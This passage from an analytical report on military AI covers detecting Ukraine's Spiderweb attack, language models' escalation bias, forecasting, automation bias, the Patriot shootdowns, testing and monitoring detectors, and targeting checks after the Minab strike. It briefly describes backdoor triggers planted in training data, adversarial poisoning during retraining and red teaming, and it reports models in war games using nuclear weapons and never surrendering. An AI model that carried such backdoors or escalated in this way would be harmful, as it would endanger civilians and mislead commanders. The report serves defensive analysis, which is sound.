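Axios' *How Ukraine's "Spiderweb" ensnared Russia* (2025) quotes President Zelensky as saying the operation took "one year, six months, and nine days" from the start of planning. Ukrainian agents spent months of that time inside Russia, so there was plenty to detect. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a Ukrainian couple living in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk set up front companies and rented warehouses. They assembled 150 drones and eight cabins, bought vehicles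 and hired Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying.

Each of these steps had a harmless explanation:

| What happened | Who might have noticed | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New companies rented warehouses | Landlords, tax officials | A small haulage business |
| Agents smuggled in drone parts and explosives | Customs officers, for the explosives | For the parts, a hobby or repair shop; for the explosives, none |
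| A cabin had a roof that could open | Drivers, roadside inspectors | A hunting shelter |
| A cabin burned and exploded, killing its driver | Local police | An electrical fault |
| Trucks stopped near several bomber bases on one day | Traffic cameras | Drivers taking a break |
| Drones sent live video over mobile networks | Phone companies | Ordinary video calls |

The explosives are the exception in the table. Customs officers and police look for explosives everywhere, so these could be detected with luck, equipment and effort, without anyone having to imagine the attack. A search that found them would have stopped it even if nobody present knew what they were for.

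A driver did notice the opening roof. According to Forces News, he saw that a cabin roof had shifted and found drones inside. Shocked, he phoned his employer, who told him that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for monitoring wildlife. He could not see the explosives, so he believed the story and had the roof repaired. Even perfect object recognition would only have identified drones in a cabin, which the driver already knew about. To suspect an attack, he would have needed a reason to connect drones in a lorry with an air base thousands of kilometres from the front.

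Could software have made that connection without anyone suggesting it? Suppose that on any given day one truck in 1,000 is within a few miles of a bomber base. The chance that five unrelated trucks are all near one on the same day is:

(1/1,000)^5 = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000

If ownership records had linked the trucks, this would have been a striking coincidence. But a haulier with an air force contract would produce the same pattern, so an investigator would still have had to visit the trucks. The agents could also have registered each truck to a different company.

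The larger difficulty is that someone has to choose to compare truck owners with the locations of bomber bases. Otherwise, the software must search every possible combination of records. With 30 kinds of record, there are 4,060 ways to combine three of them. If each combination has a one in 1,000 chance of looking suspicious on an ordinary day, the software raises about four false alarms a day, and the number grows quickly when it combines four or five kinds at a time. Imagining possible attacks helps largely because it leaves fewer coincidences to check.

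The attack was also less novel than it may appear. Russia knew that Ukraine wanted to hit its bombers and that small drones could destroy expensive equipment. Only the place of launch was unfamiliar. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) treats new uses of existing weapons as a common type of surprise, and argues that unplanned uses of technology may now be more dangerous than unforeseen inventions. In Bar's terms, the attack seems to lie between a situational and a fundamental surprise.

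Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about data applied very unevenly to the two sides. The defenders had no recording of a similar attack, while the attackers could photograph the kind of aircraft they were targeting at leisure, because Ukrainian museums have old Soviet bombers. CSIS says that Ukrainian planners studied these bombers to find weak points and probably used them to train image-recognition software, although nobody has confirmed that the drones used such software to aim.

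Most of these details come from Ukrainian officials. Much less is public about what Russian security services saw or whether they used AI to look for threats, so the operation is not evidence that an AI system failed. It is better evidence for precautions that work against many kinds of attack. Among other measures, CSIS recommends stronger hangars, which would protect a bomber from drones whether they came from a lorry, a barge or the woods.

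### Language models as analysts

A language model can suggest what an enemy might do next, and an analyst can question it for as long as she likes. Its suggestions are useful only if she knows which way it is biased. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared what seven models recommended in 400 expert-written scenarios covering military escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances.

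Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models also often advised less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

The benchmark measures advice, not predictions. Still, an analyst who asked such a model to play the Russian leadership might get more cautious decisions than the real leadership would make, and so miss an attack. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may have different biases. The variation between models is the more lasting finding, because it means an intelligence agency can change the advice its analysts get just by changing supplier.

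In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises and chose their moves from a scale that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 crises, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No model surrendered, even when it was losing badly.

A model that behaved like this when asked to play an enemy would tend to overestimate the danger, and an agency that relied on it might mistake an ordinary exercise for preparations for war. However, 21 games between three models is a small experiment, and players in a war game may escalate because escalation seems to be part of the game. The games don't show how often a model would raise a false alarm when given real intelligence reports.

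### Winning at questions that people have asked

Better evidence that language models can forecast comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems estimate the chances of the same future events. A system from the company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 an AI reportedly won one of the Cups. The main weakness of tests on past crises is that a model may have memorised the answers. That was not possible in the Cups, because the answers did not exist when the systems made their forecasts.

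AI systems have become competitive with skilled people at predicting world events, even though those events are messy, data about them are incomplete, and governments react to one another. This counts against the strongest version of the sceptical argument. It fits better with Brenner's actual conclusion, since he expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts.

A tournament is a poor test of forecasts about very rare events, though, because they hardly affect the average score, much as a rare threat hardly affects an average error. One common scoring rule is the logarithmic error used to train neural networks, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

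Suppose the true chance of a surprise attack this season is 2 per cent. One forecaster says 2 per cent and another says 0.1 per cent. If no attack comes, their logarithmic scores are −0.020 and −0.001, so the overconfident forecaster is slightly ahead. If an attack comes, they score −3.9 and −6.9, and the overconfident forecaster is far behind. Over many seasons the careful forecaster should win, but in any single season there is a 98 per cent chance that the worse forecast scores higher on this question. An army can therefore learn little from one season's win about how a system handles such risks.

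A system that answers forecasting questions also depends on someone to write them. Writing "Will drones launched from trucks hit Russian bomber bases in June 2025?" would have required already thinking of the attack, which was the hard part. The question alone would have given Russian guards enough information to start searching trucks. A system's success in answering questions is therefore weak evidence that it would have thought of that one.

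Asking about harm instead of the method of attack avoids some of this problem. "Will Russia lose ten or more military aircraft at its own bases in June?" doesn't mention trucks or drones, so a forecaster could give it a sensible probability without imagining how the losses would happen. If the probability rose from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the air force would not know what to search for, but it could move its bombers or put them under cover. Questions about harm are less precise, but they may be the only ones available for an attack that nobody has imagined.

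Automated forecasting makes this more practical. A team of people can follow perhaps a few dozen questions closely, whereas software could update thousands every day, including questions about places and targets that no analyst covers. A language model could also write many of the questions. One way to test it would be to seal its list at the start of each year and later check whether the list included the events that came as a surprise. The length of the list would matter as much as the number of hits, since a list of 20,000 scenarios would include almost anything.

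If a defender's list of likely attacks comes from a model that anyone can use, an attacker can ask the same model for the most likely ways to strike an air base, assume that the guards are watching for those, and plan a different one.

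## Do human reviewers catch what the system leaves out?

Armed forces that use these systems usually promise that a person will check the output. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, criticises the assumption that software errors hardly matter because human oversight will correct them. That assumption is weakest when the software misses a threat. A reviewer can check an alert against the recording and reject a false one, but if the software doesn't flag a hostile aircraft, there is no alert to check.

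In the earlier example of 100,000 radar tracks, the software flags 1,008 and leaves 98,992 unflagged, two of them hostile. Suppose staff check 1,000 of the unflagged tracks at random and recognise any hostile aircraft they see. The chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1,000/98,992)^2 ≈ 2 per cent

At two minutes per track, this takes 33 hours. Reviewers would need to check about 29,000 tracks to have an even chance of finding one, which would take more than 960 hours.

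A random check of the unflagged tracks that finds no hostile aircraft isn't very reassuring. Even if 300 of those tracks were hostile aircraft, a check of 1,000 would miss them all about 5 per cent of the time.

### Better places to look

Staff can improve their chances by choosing which tracks to check. They might start with those just below the alert threshold, which could include a familiar threat with a poor radar echo. They could also check tracks that look unlike the training data. Suppose an out-of-distribution detector marks 2,000 of the unflagged tracks as unfamiliar, and has a 50 per cent chance of marking each hostile one. If staff check a random half of those 2,000, they have about a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one hostile aircraft in the same 33 hours of work.

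Neither method would find the bakery van with a bomb inside, because it looked familiar and got a very low score. Some random checks are therefore still worthwhile. They also give a fairer estimate of how many threats the system misses overall, since checks aimed at odd cases show only how it handles those cases.

Another option is a separate team that searches the raw recordings without seeing the software's results. Suppose the team watches ten days of video of the road past the base and finds 20 vehicles that later prove dangerous. If the software flagged only 10 of them, it probably misses about half of such vehicles. The true share could be higher, because the team may overlook the same well-disguised vehicles as the software. The recordings also have to be unfiltered. If a radar filter has already removed slow objects, for example, the team can't find them either.

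### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

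*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Their own experiment tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, also young and university-educated, who had taken the same test in 2022.

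Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave a first answer, then in eight of the nine conditions received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

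The main results cover the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

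The second row understates the problem because it also counts trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public nearly one time in five. These estimates adjust for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores. Adjusting for practice scores matters because the public's were little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

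The last row probably overstates distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should have been about 519 trials with AI advice. The results cover 516, so they seem to include nearly all of them, even those where the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

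The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the advice, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. West Point's training may explain this, but the experiment can't establish that, because the cadets had also chosen a military career and took the test three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common.

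Older research gives some reason to expect worse results in the field than in the experiment. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment's adviser was wrong about half the time, which should have made people more likely to check its advice. An analyst whose software has been right for weeks has less reason to check the next result. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults, the source of the public sample, also found that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident.

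Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A Maven user who sees a yellow box around a possible target has no such chance. Requiring users to form their own opinion first would take time, but Kahn and colleagues report that encouraging people to verify results independently is among the most effective measures against automation bias.

The experiment didn't test errors of omission. Participants saw every aircraft and had to judge each one, so nobody could overlook one just because the AI hadn't raised an alarm. The results are therefore relevant to how well officers might reject false alarms, but have hardly any bearing on whether they would notice a threat the software missed.

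### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that reviewers can fail to reject even a false alarm. In March, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot's software followed programmed rules rather than ones learned from examples, but its crews had a task similar to reviewing an AI's recommendation.

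The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK's summary of its inquiry, the programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

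The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the Tornado an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the pilots. But the lack of a reply was already one of the software's criteria for a hostile missile, so it added little independent evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

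US Central Command's inquiry blamed the transponder and found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also blamed the transponder, but it listed the rules, the classification criteria and the crew's training among the causes. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms.

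In the second case, the software misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two Patriot batteries made the same mistake and that soldiers violated launch procedures. The published summary of the inquiry doesn't explain how. If both batteries' software used the same rules, their agreement was weak evidence that the target was a missile.

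The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms, slightly more than the nine real missiles. The board said that a largely automatic system suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control.

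Giving operators more control helps only if they know when to doubt the system. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley (2007) notes that earlier tests had found that the software misclassified aircraft and missiles, but that crew training didn't cover this. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Hawley cites automation bias, but traces it largely to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

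Those decisions had also narrowed what the crews expected to see. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of other aircraft had faded. The crews checking the software therefore had a bias similar to the software's. One remedy, from the Defense Science Board's full report as quoted by Hawley, is to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

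### Speed and volume

The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was heading for them. Reviewers of planned strikes can usually take longer, unless there are too many targets. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran by 6 April, 38 days into the campaign. That is about 340 a day.

The figure doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each target, and it includes any strikes in which AI played no part. There appears to be no public count of the targets AI proposed or of those reviewers rejected. A rejection rate would be especially useful. If independent checks showed that 5 per cent of proposals were wrong but reviewers rejected only 1 per cent, most errors would be getting through.

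When a system proposes more targets, the number of errors that reviewers miss can grow faster than the number of proposals. Suppose a team has 240 working hours a day to review proposed targets, and 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong. With 100 proposals a day, it can spend 144 minutes on each. If that is enough to catch 90 per cent of the errors, one wrong target gets through every two days. With 1,000 proposals a day, the team has about 14 minutes for each. If it then catches only 60 per cent of the errors, 20 wrong targets get through every day, 40 times as many as before.

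Software can find a possible target in seconds, but phoning someone who knows the building takes as long as it did before. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that before Maven Smart System, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was tedious and probably caused errors, but each transfer gave someone a chance to notice something odd.

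Witnesses at a US congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was about the humanitarian effects of military AI (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). The Patriot cases support the general concern, but they can't show how often reviewers approved wrong targets in Iran. Evidence from Gaza is disputed. One Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender proposed, but Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

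### People miss unusual things too

Defenders of AI can argue that without it, the work falls to tired analysts using old images. Analysts reviewed the Minab school building several times without anyone correcting its military label. In Somalia, an algorithm found a man in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Software doesn't get bored, and if it handles routine footage well, analysts have more time for unusual cases.

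This is a strong argument against relying on people alone, but it doesn't show that adding software makes them better at finding unusual threats. Analysts who search everything may spot an odd lorry by chance, but those who look only at alerts won't see it unless the software flags it. They may also not realise that changed conditions have made the software unreliable, as Probasco, Burtell and colleagues warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024).

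A controlled comparison could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would give the same recordings to the software alone and to three groups of analysts working the same shifts: one without the software, one that sees the software's results first, and one that sees them only after recording its own judgement. The recordings would contain familiar threats, unfamiliar threats and harmless oddities, and the researchers would count misses and false alarms separately for each type.

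The comparison would need a lot of footage. If one group finds 60 per cent of unfamiliar threats and the other finds 40 per cent, each group would have to be shown about 100 such threats for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The threats must also be rare, or the analysts will be more alert than they would be at work. At one unfamiliar threat per 1,000 clips and half a minute per clip, each group would need about 830 hours, or a working week for 21 analysts. A large military could spare that much staff time, but neither the West Point experiment nor the Patriot inquiries made such a comparison.

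The organisers would also have to keep the unfamiliar threats secret from the analysts and the software's developers, because anyone who expects a lorry with an opening roof will check lorry roofs.

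## Which tests and operating limits guard against these failures?

Testing a system before anyone relies on it can reveal threats that its reviewers would never get to see. But measuring how often it misses a particular threat takes examples of that threat. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the system finds all of n independent examples is (1 − p)^n. When it does find them all, testers usually take as an upper bound the miss rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

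(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 examples without a miss. One miss raises the number needed to about 473, and two raise it to about 628. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent would probably fail the 300-example test, because it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through without a miss.

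The base has recordings of two motorcycle attacks. If the system detects both, the exact upper bound on its miss rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is still 78 per cent. Even this test requires the developers to keep both recordings out of the training data. Rare harmless things are just as hard to test. If the system raises no false alarms on five recordings of foreign ambulances, it might still flag up to 45 per cent of such ambulances.

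The examples must also be independent. Three hundred frames of one lorry from one camera count for little more than one example, because a system that recognises the lorry in the first frame will probably recognise it in the rest. For a threat that nobody has recorded, n is zero and there is no bound.

### Where test examples come from

Developers usually test on held-out data, which are examples that they set aside before training. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study of how the US Air Force tests AI, is a useful baseline for what such tests could do three years ago. It treats held-out data as a way to detect a general fall in performance. But held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training data and have the same gaps. If nobody collected images in freezing weather, neither set contains any, and the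 test score can't show how well the system works in frost.

The study also describes backdoor attacks, in which an enemy plants altered examples in the training data so that the system behaves normally until a trigger appears, which might be a painted mark on a lorry's roof. The National Academies call testing for every possible trigger intractable.

Simulation can supply the missing test cases, including attacks that would be too dangerous to film. It also lets testers change one factor at a time, which the Air Force did not do in its missile-recognition test. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, supports exercises that combine live, recorded and simulated elements, so testers can use real sensors against some simulated enemies.

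However, the 3 / n bound then applies to the attacks that the designers simulated. The real miss rate has two parts:

miss rate = (share of attacks like the simulated ones × miss rate on those) + (share of other attacks × miss rate on those)

Suppose a system finds all of 10,000 simulated lorry bombs, so its miss rate on that kind of attack is almost certainly below 0.03 per cent. If one real attack in ten is unlike anything in the simulation, and the system misses 80 per cent of those, its overall miss rate is about 8 per cent. Testers might change that figure by thinking of new ways an attack could happen, but not by simulating another million lorry bombs.

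### Before the system is in use

Developers can start by writing down the assumptions behind the system's objective. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Pentagon's AI office, propose a procedure for this in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Developers state a main claim, that the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk within a defined scope of operation, and then assemble evidence for it. One supporting claim might be that an attacker has to bring the weapon up to the base's fence. Anyone who has heard of small drones could challenge that assumption once it is written down, but it is much harder to challenge when it exists only in the choice of training data.

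This safeguard addresses the problem of an objective that fits an earlier war or a different place. It could also expose disagreements about who is responsible for what. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, but Palantir did not consider that its job. A written claim that "the software detects outdated records", with a named person responsible for the evidence, would probably have revealed this disagreement before the war. Kapusta and colleagues describe a similar case in which one team tests whether software can be hacked, a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither asks whether misleading sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. Their paper sets out a procedure but has no results from using it, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The procedure mostly takes staff time, and people may fill in the forms and never look at them again.

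Separate scores for each threat type prevent a good average from hiding a bad result. If a test contains 990 vans and ten motorcycles, all carrying bombs, a system that finds every van and misses every motorcycle has a miss rate of 1 per cent. Similarly, Maven's overall reported accuracy hid a much lower figure for bad weather. Each type needs its own 300 examples, so testing ten types takes 3,000. For most rare types, the testers will have to report a very wide range, such as 0 to 78 per cent. A buyer may find that unhelpful, but it shows that the true miss rate is unknown.

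Red teams, groups who play the enemy during testing, look for failures the developers did not think of. The National Academies want them to work closely with the testers, so that each weakness a red team finds becomes a regular test. They also want red teams to try physical methods, such as camouflage and decoys, as well as computer attacks. There is good evidence that deliberate searching finds failures that ordinary tests miss. In one demonstration, researchers made small changes to stop signs that caused an image classifier to label them as speed limit signs.

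A red team's results don't give a miss rate. If five out of six tricks succeed, the system might be weak or the team might be talented, and the result doesn't show how often an enemy would try those tricks. A team of engineers who trained together may also share the developers' assumptions, so for a system guarding a base, it might be worth hiring someone from outside engineering, such as a lorry driver.

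DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme on this kind of surprise, called SAIL-ON, in 2019. Some teams invented new situations, and others built software that had to detect and adapt to them without advance information about what they would be. Much of the published work used games, including Monopoly and a version of Angry Birds, because the organisers could change a rule or an object partway through and record whether the software detected it. Some of the software detected and adapted to some changes, but results varied by game and by kind of change. Because a new rule in Monopoly is very different from a disguised lorry, SAIL-ON is better evidence that undisclosed changes are a workable way to test software than that software can pass such a test in the field.

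### Who does the testing in 2026?

Independent testing in the United States has shrunk since the National Academies wrote. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges independently whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). His order cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which cites the same audit.

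| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30, then 45 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

The number of programmes fell partly because some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The gap in oversight of fast-track programmes is harder to explain. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes, which skip some of the usual purchasing steps, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110.

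GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

The office also lost outside experts. Within weeks of the order, the Pentagon ended all work for DOT&E by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre it funds, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Bill LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, said that testing complex weapons takes people "you can't just grab off the street", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Even so, DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* says that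 its workforce and methods must keep pace with AI and autonomy.

These figures all combine AI with ships and missiles, and the armed services run most tests themselves, so the cuts don't show that Maven is tested less than before. But the cuts leave fewer people outside a programme who can insist on a difficult test that may embarrass the developers, such as one with unfamiliar threats.

On 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, which now require a military identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of US weaknesses. This is a reasonable concern, since a list of the threats a detector misses would be very useful to an attacker. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative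 Donald Norcross replied that publishing the findings helps get critical faults fixed, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A compromise would be to publish how many examples of each threat type the testers used, without the scores.

### While the system is running

Once a system is in use, monitors can help address data drift and unfamiliar objects by checking for inputs unlike the training data or for a fall in performance. The National Academies doubted that an AI model could reliably monitor itself in this way, writing that such models "do not know what they do not know". They suggested testing the monitor separately by deliberately making the model fail and checking whether the monitor detects it.

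Gradual changes are the hardest to detect. Dirt builds up on a lens over months, so a monitor that compares each week's images with the previous week's may never raise an alert. Comparing them with the original training images is more likely to reveal the change. A routine update to a sensor's software can also change the data enough to affect performance.

The best public evidence on unfamiliar objects comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments with birds and aircraft, in which the most effective monitor also rejected most of the familiar aircraft. A monitor therefore takes up people's attention, but what the screen shows them can reduce how much it takes. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes a display for a submarine's periscope that shows the operator when the software needs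 help to classify a ship. In the paper's example, the software can't classify a fishing boat as military or civilian. A coloured overlay shows that it was giving weight to the boat's harpoon, which the operator can see is for fishing. The display is a design concept, and the team, from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, has not tested it on crews.

A stricter safeguard is to limit where, when and against what the system may operate. The base might allow scores only for vans and lorries on the main road in daylight, because the test data covers only those cases. In any other case, the software would display "not tested" instead of a number. British investigators partly blamed the 2003 Tornado shootdown on the Patriot's overly broad criteria, which supports limiting target types.

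Operating limits work much better against false alarms than against misses. Preventing a weapon from firing outside its tested area keeps it from hitting a bus there, but a detector that is switched off at night will miss any bomb that arrives then. An enemy who learns of the limit may attack at night, so guards have to cover whatever the software doesn't. Commanders will also want to waive the limits when they are short of time, which is when untested conditions are most likely to arise.

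Expiry dates on target records reduce the kind of error that put the Minab school on a target list. In the earlier example of 1,000 military buildings, about 20 labels were wrong after ten years without a review. If each record expired two years after its last review, and staff spread the reviews evenly, about two would be wrong at any time. At half an hour per building, the 500 reviews a year would take 250 hours, or about six weeks' work for one analyst.

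That estimate depends on every review being accurate, and at Minab several reviews did not lead to a correction. An analyst should therefore be able to renew a record only by stating the building's current use and the evidence for it. The software also has to remove an expired target from the list until someone renews it. Warnings alone seem to have failed before the Minab strike, because commanders reportedly set them aside. If expired targets were removed automatically, a commander in a hurry would have to justify putting one back.

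### Checking targets after Minab

Independent verification means checking a target against a source that does not depend on the original record. Defense One (2026) argues that before the Minab strike, Central Command apparently failed to check the Defense Intelligence Agency's data against those of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specialises in maps and satellite images. US doctrine has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did the vetting.

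Civilian-harm teams offered another check through reviews that included mapping a target's civilian surroundings and assessing who might be there. According to the Los Angeles Times, these reviews were not mandatory but had become routine before cuts left fewer than 20 people across several of these teams. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry were not sure that a review would have raised questions about the school.

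Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg report, says that the command, Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven have altered the software in dozens of ways. Besides looking for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

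Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases. If it flags a school, someone has to change the record by hand, or the wrong label will remain when staff next draw up a target list. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not remove targets by itself, so a commander can overrule a correct warning.

Whether an AI checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks depends mostly on what information the checker receives. Suppose 100 wrong targets reach a checker that catches 80 per cent of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the earlier ones, 20 wrong targets remain. But if 50 of the 100 errors come from a record that the checker also relies on, it misses all of those and 10 of the other 50, so 60 remain.

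Using a different company's model would not help much if both models read the same out-of-date entry. The same model might catch the error if it also received a recent photograph and the school's website, so the extra open-source information is perhaps the most promising of the reported changes. Both systems could still fail where civilians leave few traces online, or where a building's appearance would mislead anyone, as with a clinic in an old barracks.

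Another risk is that the new checks fit the last mistake too closely. Software improved after Minab will presumably be good at finding playgrounds, but it may be less good at detecting that a commander has moved out of a house and a family has moved in, because satellite images don't show that change.

So far the only public evidence that the changes work is the anonymous report that Maven had caught some anomalies. Central Command could test the checker further by planting known errors in a practice target list and counting how many it finds. The errors should include several kinds that the checker's developers have not seen. As with rare threats, showing that the checker misses fewer than 1 per cent of schools would take about 300 planted schools, in different places and with different kinds of evidence.

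### After an incident

The last safeguard is to retrain the system on its mistakes or change its rules. This helps prevent repeat failures. After Petrov's false alarm, for example, Soviet engineers filtered out the reflected sunlight that had caused it. Sometimes the benefit is clear, as when updates raised Maven's accuracy during its 2017 trial.

However, an incident supplies very few new examples. If developers retrain the base's system after the first drone attack from a lorry, and it then recognises a second such attack, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 95 per cent. Developers can add simulated lorries with other roofs and colours, but the next attack may come from something other than a lorry, such as a barge.

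Retraining also gives an enemy another chance to interfere. The National Academies warn that an adversary can manipulate a system's training data after deployment as well as before. An attacker might drive empty lorries with opening roofs past the base every day, until staff have labelled hundreds of them harmless and the system learns to ignore them.

Training a system to find one threat can make it worse at finding another. Kapusta and colleagues call for retesting at intervals and after significant events, with careful control over which version is in use. For the base, that means rerunning all 3,000 test examples after each update, including the ones the old version passed. If the developers also used those examples to decide how to retrain the system, they have to collect new examples to measure how it handles cases it wasn't tuned for.

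## What do law and military policy require?

No treaty on armed conflict mentions bias, as SIPRI points out, and none sets a maximum error rate for software. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places its duties on the people who plan and order attacks, whatever tools they use.

The most detailed rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but its central rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds every side in a war.

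### What an attacker has to do

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at military targets. A crop sprayer is still a civilian object even if a system labels it as a rocket launcher with 94 per cent confidence. If a commander sincerely believes the label and orders an attack, whether he has broken the law depends largely on what he did to check it.

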